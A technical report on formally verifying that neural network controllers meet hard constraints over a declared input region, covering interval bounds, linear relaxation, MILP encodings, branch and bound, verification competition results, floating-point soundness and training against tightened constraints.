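# Guaranteeing hard constraints for neural network controllers over a declared input region

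## The task: constraints that must hold for every input in a stated region

A neural network controller maps a measurement to an action. The measurement might be a robot's position and speed, or the electricity demand at every point of a grid. The action might be a motor torque, or the output of each power station. Some limits on the action or its consequences allow no exceptions. For example, a motor has a maximum torque, a power line has a maximum current, and a vehicle has to stay clear of obstacles. Engineers call these hard constraints. The task is to prove that a controller satisfies them for every input in a stated region, including inputs that nobody has tested.

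This matters in power dispatch and in model predictive control (MPC), where researchers train neural networks to replace optimization solvers. Grid operators decide how much each plant produces by solving the optimal power flow problem, which is to find the cheapest generation that meets demand within the limits of generators, voltages and lines. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained networks that produce an answer at least 40 times faster than a conventional solver. An MPC controller solves an optimization over a short future horizon at every time step and applies the first action. Chung and Kousik (2026) point out in *ShardNet* that this can take too long on a complicated system, which is why researchers train networks to stand in for it. In both cases the limits are written into the solver's problem, but the network that replaces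 the solver lacks them unless somebody builds them in.

### The claim in symbols

Let x be the input, u the action, and u = π(x) the controller. Much of the theory concerns networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each layer except the last maps its input z to max(0, Wz + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of biases, and the max is taken entry by entry. The last layer leaves out the max. Each ReLU is either off, with output zero, or on, with an output that is affine in its input. If we know which units are on, the whole network reduces to a single affine map. A ReLU network therefore divides the input space into flat-sided pieces and applies an affine formula on each. This structure makes exact proofs possible, but they take a lot of computation because there are so many pieces.

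The declared input region D is the bounded set of inputs for which someone claims a guarantee, usually a box or another flat-sided shape. The constraints take the form g(x, u) ≤ 0, with one component of g for each limit. The claim is then

g(x, π(x)) ≤ 0 for all x in D.

An equality, such as the balance of supply and demand, can be written in the same form, as two opposite inequalities. The actions that meet all the constraints at a given x make up the feasible set F(x) = {u : g(x, u) ≤ 0}, and the claim is that π(x) lies in F(x) for every x in D. *DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) uses a conditional version, in which the output must satisfy a condition C for every x in a box that satisfies a condition P. Its example is a vehicle that must stop if an object comes in front of it.

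The worst-case violation measures how far a network is from meeting the claim. It is the largest amount by which π(x) exceeds any limit, over all x in D, and the claim holds exactly when it is zero. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) defined it this way for dispatch networks, as a maximum over the whole input domain rather than a data set.

### A system with one state and one action

A very small system is enough to show most of the difficulties. Its state is a single number x, and one step later the state is

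x⁺ = 1.2x + u.

With u = 0 the state grows by 20% per step, so the controller has to counteract that growth. The actuator (the device that carries out the action) is limited to |u| ≤ 0.5. The declared region is |x| ≤ c, and the next state must also lie in it, so |x⁺| ≤ c.

Take c = 1. The condition on the next state is −1 ≤ 1.2x + u ≤ 1. Solving for u and adding the actuator limit gives the allowed interval

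max(−0.5, −1 − 1.2x) ≤ u ≤ min(0.5, 1 − 1.2x).

For x between −5/12 and 5/12, roughly ±0.42, only the actuator limit matters. Beyond that the interval shrinks from one side:

| x | allowed u | width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | −0.5 to 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 1 | −0.5 to −0.2 | 0.3 |

The allowed range of u is narrowest at x = 1, where it is [−0.5, −0.2], and at x = −1, where it is [0.2, 0.5]. The rule u = −0.4x satisfies the claim because |u| never exceeds 0.4 and the next state is 0.8x. So does any rule u = −kx with k from 0.2 to 0.5.

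Whether the task is possible depends on c. At the edge x = c, the next-state condition becomes u ≤ c − 1.2c = −0.2c, while the strongest push available is −0.5. An allowed action therefore exists only if −0.5 ≤ −0.2c, which means c ≤ 2.5. States nearer to zero need less push, so this bound is enough for the whole region. For c = 3, the strongest push from x = 3 leads to 3.6 − 0.5 = 3.1, which is outside the region. Even under that push, x⁺ − 2.5 = 1.2(x − 2.5), so any excess over 2.5 grows by a fifth at every step, and no choice of controller or amount of training can prevent this. At c = 2.5 the task is possible, but the only allowed action at x = 2.5 is u = −0.5, and a network whose output is even slightly higher breaks the constraint.

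The choice of region is part of the claim, which is false for every controller if the region is too large, and easy to prove but nearly useless if it is tiny. Control theory has a related notion that doesn't involve neural networks. *Analytical Volume Analysis for the Finite-time Controllable Region* (2022) defines the set of states that N bounded actions can bring back to the origin. In this example, that set is |x| ≤ 2.5(1 − 1.2⁻ᴺ). The bound is about 0.42 for one step and 2.1 for ten, and it never reaches 2.5.

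The figure 2.5 equals 0.5/(1.2 − 1), so it also depends on the model being right. If the true growth factor is 1.25, the limit drops to 2, and a proof for c = 2.3 that is correct for the model does not apply to the real system.

### Why tests and penalties leave the claim unproved

A test set is a finite sample of D. One failing test refutes the claim, but no number of passing tests establishes it. With c = 1, start from the safe rule −0.4x and add the spike

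s(x) = 400·[max(0, x − 0.899) − 2·max(0, x − 0.9) + max(0, x − 0.901)],

which is zero except within 0.001 of x = 0.9, where it rises to 0.4. The sum is a ReLU network with five units. At x = 0.9 it outputs 0.04 and the next state is 1.12, well outside the region. The offending inputs fill an interval about 0.0006 wide in a region of width 2, and a thousand uniformly random test points all miss it about three times in four.

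Training does not rule out milder versions of that network, and tests can miss violations more easily as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs, a grid of 100 points per axis has 10²⁰ points. Giraud and colleagues tested their dispatch networks on 5,000 demand scenarios, then computed certified upper bounds on the violations. The bounds were larger than the worst violations found in testing. Some of that difference may be slack in the bounds rather than real violations that the tests missed, but the tests alone could not have settled which. Tests can prove that a constraint holds throughout the region only when combined with a limit on how much the output can change between test points, and that limit has to be derived from the network itself.

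Sampling can support a weaker claim. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) separates hard guarantees, which rest on bounds over every cell of a partition of the region, from "probably approximately correct" guarantees, which rest on samples. The second kind states with high confidence that only a small fraction of inputs can violate the constraint. For instance, 3,000 independent tests without a failure give 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of inputs fail. That may be adequate for some purposes, but a controller that acts ten times a second on inputs from the same distribution could still violate the constraint about once every hundred seconds.

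The other common approach is a soft penalty, a term in the training loss that charges for violations. With training inputs xᵢ and desired actions yᵢ, a typical loss is

Σᵢ (π(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ max(0, g(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)))²,

where the weight λ sets the price of a violation. This makes the constraint something the optimizer can trade away. In the example, suppose the loss at x = 1 is u², so that doing nothing is cheapest, while the constraint needs u ≤ −0.2. Minimizing u² + λ·max(0, u + 0.2)² gives u = −0.2λ/(1 + λ), which misses the limit by 0.2/(1 + λ). With λ = 9 the action is −0.18 and the next state is 1.02. A larger λ shrinks the miss, and no finite λ removes it.

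This defect can be fixed, so the case should not rest on it alone. Without the square, the penalty λ·max(0, u + 0.2) gives exactly −0.2 once λ reaches 0.4. Other penalties have a worse defect. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) criticize adding the constraint function itself, times a fixed coefficient, to the loss. In their example, the task is to minimize cos x on [0, π/2] subject to sin x ≤ ε, for some ε between 0 and 1, and the right answer is x = arcsin ε. The weighted sum cos x + c·sin x (where c is the coefficient) has its minimum at π/2 when c < 1, which breaks the constraint, and at 0 when c > 1, which satisfies it but makes cos x larger than necessary. No coefficient gives the right answer. They explicitly exempt classical penalties on the violation alone, like those in the previous paragraph, from this criticism.

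The more basic problem is that every penalty of this sort applies only at the training inputs. The network with the spike incurs no penalty unless a training input falls in the interval where it violates the constraint. Goyal and colleagues also note that even zero violations on the training set do not guarantee that the constraint holds at other inputs.

In experiments, penalties often bring a network closer to satisfying its constraints, but proving that it satisfies them requires a separate method. In *HardNet*, Min and Azizan (2024) fitted a function on [−2, 2] whose output had to avoid certain zones, using 50 training points from [−1.2, 1.2]. The maximum violation on the test points was 3.70 with a penalty and 3.16 without one. The region extended past the training data, which is a hard case for any penalty. In a second experiment, a simulated wheeled vehicle had to steer around two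 obstacles, and the penalty cut the maximum violation accumulated along a path from 157.62 to 6.92. The plotted paths looked collision-free but still violated the safety constraints, which required more distance from the obstacles than avoiding a collision does. For dispatch networks, *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) reports that penalties lowered the proven worst-case generation violation by at least 25%.

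### What makes a claim easy or hard to prove

The form of the constraint matters most for a single action. A box, which sets separate lower and upper limits on each component of u, is very easy to enforce. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) passes the raw output z through tanh, which always lies between −1 and 1, and rescales the result. For the actuator limit above, setting u = 0.5·tanh(z) guarantees |u| ≤ 0.5 for every input and all weights. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) also builds in the limits by saturation, on the reasoning that a penalty would pull training away from the stability conditions it has to meet.

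Affine constraints, Au ≤ b, couple the components of u, as when several generators share one power line. Their feasible set is a polyhedron, which has flat faces. A general convex set may have curved faces but still contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Non-convex sets lack this property, so if a robot may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the average of two permitted actions can lead into the obstacle. Most enforcement methods do not work for non-convex sets. Chung and Kousik treat one class of them, unions of polyhedra.

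A constraint may also change with the input, as in A(x)u ≤ b(x). The actuator limit |u| ≤ 0.5 is the same everywhere, so a designer can work out the geometry of its feasible set once. But the requirement |x⁺| ≤ c becomes u ≤ c − 1.2x and −u ≤ c + 1.2x, so its feasible set shifts as x changes. Chung and Kousik make this conversion for piecewise affine systems in general. They collect all pairs (x, u) whose next state is acceptable, then fix x at its measured value and keep the actions that remain. Min and Azizan list several earlier enforcement methods that handle only fixed sets. A set that changes with x can also become empty. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assumes a non-empty feasible set at every input, as such methods generally must, but the example with c = 3 shows how a reasonable-looking specification can break that assumption.

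D is bounded partly for convenience in the proof and partly out of necessity. The rule u = −0.4x respects the actuator limit only up to |x| = 1.25, and any network whose output keeps sloping far from the origin will eventually cross a fixed limit. Goyal and colleagues use only boxes to keep the search tractable, and suggest the smallest and largest value of each input in the training data as natural bounds. These bounds are reasonable, but the guarantee no longer holds once the controller receives a value outside them. In a feedback loop, the controller's own actions can cause this, since each action affects the next input.

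The largest jump in difficulty is from constraining one output to constraining a whole trajectory. For a single pass through a ReLU network, with polyhedral sets of inputs and outputs, deciding whether some input leads to a bad output is NP-complete, and every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired the original proof and identified the number of ReLU units as the source of the hardness.

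Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that no algorithm can correctly decide, in all cases, whether a loop that runs indefinitely ever reaches a given set of states. In their construction, the physical system returns the network's output unchanged as the next state, and the network carries out one instruction of a two-counter program at each step. The loop reaches a certain set exactly when the program halts. The counters can grow without limit, so the construction does not closely resemble a motor or a grid. The theorem rules out a universal procedure, but it does not rule out a proof for any particular loop.

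The usual solution is an invariant set, a set of states that the controlled system never leaves once inside. If every x in D leads to an x⁺ in D, then by induction every later state is also in D, so a claim about one step covers all time. This is why the running example puts the same c on both x and x⁺. A controller can make D invariant only if every state in D has at least one allowed action that keeps the next state in D. Control theorists call this property control invariance, and the interval |x| ≤ c has it exactly when c ≤ 2.5. Showing this took a line of algebra for one state variable, but Chung and Kousik concede that finding such a set is not trivial in general and that this limits their method to simple systems. Disturbances, which push the state in ways the model leaves out, require a further allowance.

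### Three families of method

Methods for proving the claim differ in when they deal with the constraint. One can train the network by any means and then check it by computing its worst-case violation over all of D, or an upper bound on it. One can leave a margin by aiming for |x⁺| ≤ 0.95 instead of 1. At x = 1 the target is then u ≤ −0.25, so a network with a proven error below 0.05 still respects the real limit of −0.2. Or one can enforce the constraint by construction, through the choice of weights or an extra output layer, so that every action is feasible. Projection is a common way to do this. It replaces the raw output with the nearest point of the feasible set, so at x = 1 with c = 1, a raw output of 0 becomes −0.2, and −0.3 stays as it is. Designers often combine the three methods. A check can fail or run out of time, a margin needs room that the feasible set may not have (at c =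 2.5 there is none), and enforcement needs a feasible action to exist at every x in D.

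## Checking a trained network over the whole region

To check a trained network, an engineer computes its worst-case violation one limit at a time. For limit number j the quantity is

vⱼ = max { gⱼ(x, π(x)) : x in D },

and the claim holds exactly when no vⱼ is above zero. Tests can only give a lower bound on vⱼ. If that bound is positive, the input that produced it is a counterexample. A proof needs a sound upper bound on vⱼ that is zero or less. When zero lies between the two bounds, the question stays open until somebody tightens one of them. Researchers call a verifier complete if, given unlimited time, it always settles the question one way or the other.

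For the running example, take c = 1 and the network

π(x) = −0.4·max(0, x) + 0.4·max(0, −x),

which is the safe rule −0.4x written with two ReLU units. Call their outputs h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x). The next state is

x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.4h₁ + 0.4h₂,

and its true maximum over D is 0.8, at x = 1. A proof of x⁺ ≤ 1 therefore has 0.2 to spare. The limit x⁺ ≥ −1 is the mirror image, and the same numbers settle it.

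### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest upper bound comes from pushing a box through the network one layer at a time. Suppose every entry of a layer's input z lies between known limits l and r. Split the weight matrix into its positive entries W⁺ and its negative entries W⁻, with zeros elsewhere. Then Wz + b lies between

W⁺l + W⁻r + b and W⁺r + W⁻l + b,

and the ReLU turns any negative endpoint into zero. This gives the box for the next layer. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network a few times.

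In the example, x lies in [−1, 1], so h₁ and h₂ both lie in [0, 1] and u lies in [−0.4, 0.4]. This proves the actuator limit |u| ≤ 0.5. The three terms of the next state x⁺ are at most 1.2, 0 and 0.4, which gives a bound of 1.6, too loose to prove x⁺ ≤ 1. To reach 1.6, x would have to be 1 in the first term, zero or less in the second, and −1 in the third. Interval arithmetic does not account for all three terms depending on the same x, and in a deep network this kind of information is lost at every layer.

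Intervals also show which units never switch within D. If the lower limit on a unit's value before the max is at least zero, the unit is affine on all of D, and if the upper limit is at most zero, its output is always zero. The remaining units, called unstable, make verification hard.

### Linear relaxation

To keep the connection with x, a verifier can bound each unstable unit by straight lines in place of constants. If s lies between l < 0 and r > 0, then

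αs ≤ max(0, s) ≤ r(s − l)/(r − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two endpoints of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the origin. The verifier starts from the quantity it wants to bound and works backwards through the layers. For an upper bound, it replaces a unit by its upper line where the unit's coefficient is positive and by its lower line where the coefficient is negative. At the end only an affine function a·x + d is left. Over a box with centre x₀ and half-widths ρ, its maximum is a·x₀ + |a|·ρ + d, with the absolute value taken entry by entry.

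In the example l = −1 and r = 1 for both units. The coefficient of h₁ is −0.4, so h₁ gets the lower line αx. The coefficient of h₂ is 0.4, so h₂ gets the upper line (1 − x)/2. Substituting gives

x⁺ ≤ 1.2x − 0.4αx + 0.2(1 − x) = (1 − 0.4α)x + 0.2,

which is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1.2 − 0.4α. With slope 0 the bound is 1.2 and the proof fails. With slope 1 it is 0.8, which certifies the constraint and happens to be exact. Any slope from 0.5 upwards is enough.

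Every slope in the range gives a sound bound, so a program can search for a good one without risking a false proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the verifier α,β-CROWN does this by gradient ascent. α,β-CROWN won that competition, which compares verifiers on shared problems each year. In larger networks, even the best slopes usually leave a gap, because the upper line lies strictly above the ReLU everywhere between its endpoints.

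### The exact encoding as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can describe a ReLU exactly, at the price of one binary variable per unit. Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, set out the standard formulation. For a unit with weights wₖ, bias b and inputs hₖ from the previous layer, it reads

s = Σₖ wₖhₖ + b
s = h − h̄
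h ≤ H·z
h̄ ≤ H̄·(1 − z)
h ≥ 0, h̄ ≥ 0, z ∈ {0, 1}.

Here h is the unit's output, h̄ is the part that the ReLU cuts off, and H and H̄ are constants. If z = 1, h̄ must be zero, so h = s, s cannot be negative, and the unit is on. If z = 0, h must be zero, so s = −h̄, s cannot be positive, and the unit is off. Writing these lines for every hidden unit, and only the first line for the output layer, reproduces the network exactly. The solver then maximizes 1.2x − 0.4h₁ + 0.4h₂ over −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and returns 0.8.

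The encoding is correct only if the constants H and H̄ are large enough that s stays between −H̄ and H over the whole region. Fang and Serra advise making both as small as that condition allows. Interval bounds give the valid values H = r and H̄ = −l. A stable unit needs no binary variable.

Constants that are too large give the solver more work. Solvers begin by letting each z take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. In the example, this step gives a bound of 0.8 with H = H̄ = 1 and 2.6 with H = H̄ = 10, so the solver has further to bring the bound down. Constants that are too small are worse, because they can make the result wrong. If H is 0.5 for the unit h₁, then x = h₁ − h̄₁ cannot exceed 0.5, so the encoding drops the inputs above 0.5 without warning and the solver reports a maximum of 0.4. It would also certify the previous section's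 controller with the spike at x = 0.9, because the spike lies among the dropped inputs. Many solvers accept rules of the form "if z = 0 then h ≤ 0" and choose the constants themselves, which removes one source of this mistake.

### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, the verifier can split the problem and bound each part separately. The maximum over D is the largest of the maxima over the parts, so the claim holds if it holds on every part. Branch and bound repeats this process. It computes a bound on the current part and discards the part if the bound is at most zero, stops if it finds a counterexample there, and otherwise splits the part again. MILP solvers use the same scheme internally, splitting on the binary variables.

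Splitting D at 0 settles the example. On [0, 1] both units are stable, with h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so x⁺ = 0.8x and the maximum is exactly 0.8. On [−1, 0] x⁺ is again 0.8x, which is never positive there. Linear bounds reproduce these formulas exactly. Plain intervals give a bound of 1.2 on [0, 1] because they add the separate worst cases of 1.2x and −0.4h₁. Cutting D into four equal pieces makes the interval bound tight enough. On [0.5, 1] it is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, which is just sufficient.

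The number of boxes, like the number of test points, grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting each input's range into four pieces gives four boxes for one input and about a million for ten. For networks with many inputs, tools therefore split on units instead. One branch adds the condition s ≥ 0 and sets h = s, and the other adds s ≤ 0 and sets h = 0. With N unstable units there are at most 2ᴺ final cases, each a linear program, so the procedure is complete, but it is practical only when most branches end early. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to its technique for including conditions like s ≥ 0 directly in the linear bounds. The tool processes large batches of branches on a graphics processor. For smaller networks it switches to the MILP encoding and takes the constants from its own optimized bounds.

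### What the shape of the constraint costs

An affine limit such as a·x + d·u ≤ e adds nothing to the encoding, since x and u are already variables in it. The verifier maximizes the linear objective a·x + d·u − e over the encoded network. The running example has four affine limits, two on the action and two on the next state, so it needs four maximizations. A limit that varies with the input is no harder to check if it is affine, as in u ≤ c − 1.2x. But if the limit is A(x)u ≤ b(x) and the matrix A depends on x, the objective contains products of x and u and is no longer linear.

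Quadratic limits are harder to check than to impose. Suppose a generator's active power p and reactive power q must satisfy p² + q² ≤ S². The permitted set is a disc, which is convex, so a designer can easily find the nearest point in it. A verifier has to maximize p² + q², and maximizing a convex function is a non-convex problem even without the network. The verifier can instead check a stricter limit, a polygon inside the disc. A regular polygon with 16 sides needs 16 linear objectives and is about 2% tighter than the original limit in the worst direction.

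The alternative is to treat squares and sines as extra activation functions, bounding them linearly above and below and splitting where the bounds are loose. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a set of power-dispatch problems built this way. A ReLU network predicts the dispatch, and a second block after it computes the violation of each physical limit using quadratic, sigmoid and trigonometric functions. The verifier then only has to show that the combined network's outputs stay below a threshold.

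With non-convex limits, the difficulty depends on the set of forbidden outputs. If a vehicle must stay out of one convex polygonal obstacle, the permitted set is non-convex but the forbidden set is convex, so one MILP can decide whether any input leads into it. If the permitted set consists of K separate polygons with m sides each, a violation must lie outside all of them, and therefore violate the constraint for at least one side of each. The verifier must check up to mᴷ combinations of sides one by one or encode them with additional binary variables.

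### How hard verification is in theory

The original NP-completeness proof comes from the paper of Katz and colleagues (2017) on Reluplex, an early exact verifier. They encoded 3-SAT, the problem of finding true or false values for a set of variables so that every clause on a list holds, where each clause joins three conditions by "or". A network with one hidden layer is enough for such an encoding. Each variable becomes an input in [0, 1]. The clause "a or not b or c" becomes the unit

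max(0, 1 − a − (1 − b) − c),

which is 0 when the clause holds and 1 when it fails. Let y₁ be 1 minus the sum of these units. For each variable, max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so let y₂ be the sum of these terms. Some input then gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on 3-SAT, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

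This encoding needs one input per logical variable, so it leaves open what happens when the number of inputs is small and only the network grows. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, answered this for networks with a single hidden layer. Each hidden unit switches on or off across a flat surface in input space. With n inputs, N such surfaces cut the space into at most

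C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k surfaces out of N. The network is affine on each region, so one linear program per region and output limit decides the claim. A hundred units could in principle have 2¹⁰⁰ on/off patterns. With two inputs, at most 5,051 of them occur in full-dimensional regions, and with five inputs at most about 79 million. For n inputs and m outputs, the worst-case running time grows like m·n²·Nⁿ⁺²/n! times the cost of one linear program, for each output limit. That is polynomial in the number of units and exponential in the number of inputs.

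Ferlez and Shoukry prove a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which take the largest of several minima of affine functions. They also extend the method to check whether the next state of a linear system stays in a given flat-sided set, as in the running example. The results do not apply to deep networks in general, where the number of affine pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. A deep network can always be rewritten in lattice form, but it may become exponentially larger.

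These bounds are fairly encouraging for controllers, because the number of inputs matters more than the number of weights, and a robot joint or a simple vehicle has only a handful of state variables. The bounds are not encouraging for a power grid with hundreds of demands as inputs.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The best-known test case comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Researchers trained 45 ReLU networks to issue its turn advisories. Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Five inputs describe the aircraft's situation, five outputs score the possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The standard test set has ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never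 finished.

In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within the time limit of 116 seconds per problem. Each proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, took less than three seconds for each of the first 46 proofs on the list.

Two simpler entrants give a rough idea of what optimized linear bounds and input splitting each contribute. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, uses optimized linear bounds without splitting and proved 54 of the 139 true properties. Agate, which uses plain intervals and splits the input region, proved 85. On a malware-detection task with about 4,000 inputs, however, SuperSimple proved 120 of the 121 properties that the winner proved, and Agate proved none. Agate was an early implementation with acknowledged bugs, so its failures may have other causes, but they are consistent with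 how quickly the number of subregions grows when many inputs are split.

The main track of the 2026 contest had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, about 94%, by proof or counterexample. Vibecheck came second with 92%, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The overall share makes the tools look somewhat better than they are, since 1,080 of the problems concern small text classifiers with 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved every one. Without them, its share is 91%. The sizes and results below are from Ladner and colleagues. Each time limit is an average, the benchmark's total time budget divided by its number of problems.

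| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | about 90 s | 12 of 12 |
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | about 27 s | 80 of 80 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | about 600 s | 32 of 32 |
| Power dispatch | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 600 s | 68 of 69 |
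| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | about 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | about 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 1,200 s | 18 of 18 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, and the size of the input region matters at least as much. The largest lattice networks have 67 million parameters, but most of these are zero and the networks have only two inputs. VGGNet-16 is larger, and its verification problems range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all of them. Most of the image problems cover only a small neighbourhood of one picture.

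The control and power benchmarks are the rows closest to this report's task, and they differ in how much they cover. The safety certificates must hold for every state in a bounded state space and require, among other things, that the system stay inside a safe set. Three tools solved all 12 certificate problems, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. The quadrotor problems are easy for the two leading tools, but the third-best tool solved only 9 of 80. The benchmark's designers replaced the quadrotor's physics with a small ReLU network trained to imitate it, to keep sines and cosines out of the problem. The proofs therefore apply to the imitation, and the difference between it and the real vehicle needs a separate bound.

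Each region in the power benchmark is a neighbourhood of one demand profile with a feasible dispatch. Its designers chose the neighbourhoods and violation thresholds so that a simple attack finds no violations. A high score on this benchmark shows that verifiers can handle power-grid physics for small changes in demand. A grid operator would want a proof over the full range of demands, which is a much larger problem.

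Verifiers still cannot solve some problems, even for small regions. One benchmark contains 60 deliberately difficult problems from image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, and α,β-CROWN solved 38. The benchmark's designer had earlier run the same verifier on 60,000 problems from these networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and about 5% timed out.

The contest also has a weakness that matters to anyone who wants to rely on a verifier, because nobody checks the proofs. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but if a tool reports that a property holds, the organizers count this as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while the next-best tool proved 123. ACT may be better at this task, but it also had ten answers marked wrong elsewhere in the main track.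 Kaulen and colleagues also report the benchmark designers' warning that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, because the designers had removed most problems with counterexamples in advance.

Other benchmarks address this by using problems with known answers. One applies the 3-SAT encoding to 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without. Another contains counterexamples planted where standard searches rarely find them. In the main track, eight of the thirteen tools had at least one answer marked wrong, and α,β-CROWN had one. Some of the answers marked wrong were counterexamples that failed the organizers' check, not false proofs.

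### Floating-point error

Even a verifier without bugs can certify a false claim, because its mathematics concerns real numbers and the controller runs on rounded ones. Single-precision (32-bit) arithmetic keeps 24 significant binary digits. Above M = 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 it can represent only every second whole number. Consider the controller

u = −0.4·(max(0, x + M) − M).

In exact arithmetic, this controller follows the safe rule −0.4x on all of D, and the largest next state is 0.8. A verifier that calculates in double precision (64-bit) gets the same figure and certifies the controller. But on a single-precision chip, x + M rounds to M for every x from 0 to 1, so the controller outputs zero. At x = 1 the next state is then 1.2, and the constraint fails for every x above 5/6.

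Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a constant of that size, but someone could insert one to get a bad controller past a verifier. In ordinary networks, rounding errors are much smaller and matter when a bound is close to the limit. The interval proof with four pieces reached exactly 1.0, the limit, so a rounding error in the seventh digit could change the result. Every proof for c = 2.5 is this tight, because there is no margin at the edge of the region.

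In 2025 the competition's organizers, Kaulen and colleagues, ran into the problem when they found that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware, so that a violation found by a tool disappeared when they replayed it. They scored the contest twice, exactly and with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Three tools had at least one answer marked wrong under exact scoring, and five did with the tolerance.

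Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance has its own flaw because it changes the property being checked. One tool can correctly prove the original property while another correctly finds a point that violates only the relaxed version. In 2026 the organizers therefore recomputed each counterexample in one fixed software environment and required its input to lie exactly in the stated region. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample kept its points, but the result could not count against a tool that had reported a proof. The organizers concede that the reference computation is also rounded, so borderline cases can still depend on numerical details.

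A user who needs a guarantee for the running controller has several remedies, which cover different errors. One is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down to protect the proof from errors in the verifier's own arithmetic. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for the tool on ordinary processors, but not on graphics processors.

Besides outward rounding, the proof needs a margin for rounding in the controller, at least as large as the difference between the outputs of the exact network and the executed one. A single-precision addition is off by at most 2⁻²⁴ times its result. For sums of about 1 that is 6·10⁻⁸, and a thousand such additions contribute at most about 6·10⁻⁵, which is small enough for most applications. In the controller with the constant M, the error of the first addition can reach about 1. Multiplied by 0.4 and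 added to 0.8, it raises the bound on the next state to 1.2. The verifier then issues no certificate, and the chip does in fact produce 1.2.

Some researchers build this allowance into the verification method. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) deals with certificates based on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a network's output can change, and cites related work on sound floating-point verification with MILP. Such an allowance is valid only for the number format and order of operations it assumes, so moving a controller to another chip or software library can require a new proof.

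Checkable proofs would help protect against both rounding errors and bugs in the verifier. The verifier would output a proof, and a smaller, simpler program would check each step. The competition's organizers name this as a long-term goal, but so far they ask for evidence only when a tool reports a violation.

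## Training against tightened constraints

A verifier can show that a network breaks a limit, but it does not repair the network. One remedy is to leave a margin by training against limits stricter than the real ones. *Ensuring DNN Solution Feasibility for Optimization Problems with Convex Constraints* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a procedure called preventive learning, which ends in a proof. The procedure measures how much room the constraints leave, finds a network size that can stay within that room, and then retrains the network on the inputs it handles worst to lower the objective value of its answers.

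Each limit has the form gⱼ(x, u) ≤ eⱼ, where x is the input, u is the network's output and eⱼ is a non-zero number. (If eⱼ is zero, adding a constant to both sides fixes that.) Tightening by a rate η replaces the limit with

gⱼ(x, u) ≤ eⱼ − η|eⱼ|.

Two kinds of constraint need no tightening. The last layers of the network clip each component of u to its own lower and upper limit, so those limits always hold. Substitution eliminates linear equalities. In power dispatch, for instance, the network predicts the output of every generator except one, and the remaining generator (the slack generator) supplies whatever is needed to balance supply and demand. Its capacity limits must then be tightened along with the other inequalities.

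### How much room the constraints leave

If the tightening is too strong, some inputs in D no longer have any allowed action, and there is nothing for the network to learn there. The largest rate that avoids this is

Δ = min over x in D of [ max over u of ( min over j of (eⱼ − gⱼ(x, u)) / |eⱼ| ) ],

where u stays within its clipping limits. For a given input and action, the innermost minimum is the relative slack of the tightest limit. The maximum picks the action with the most slack, and the outer minimum finds the input where even the best action has little. Every input in D keeps an allowed action exactly when η ≤ Δ.

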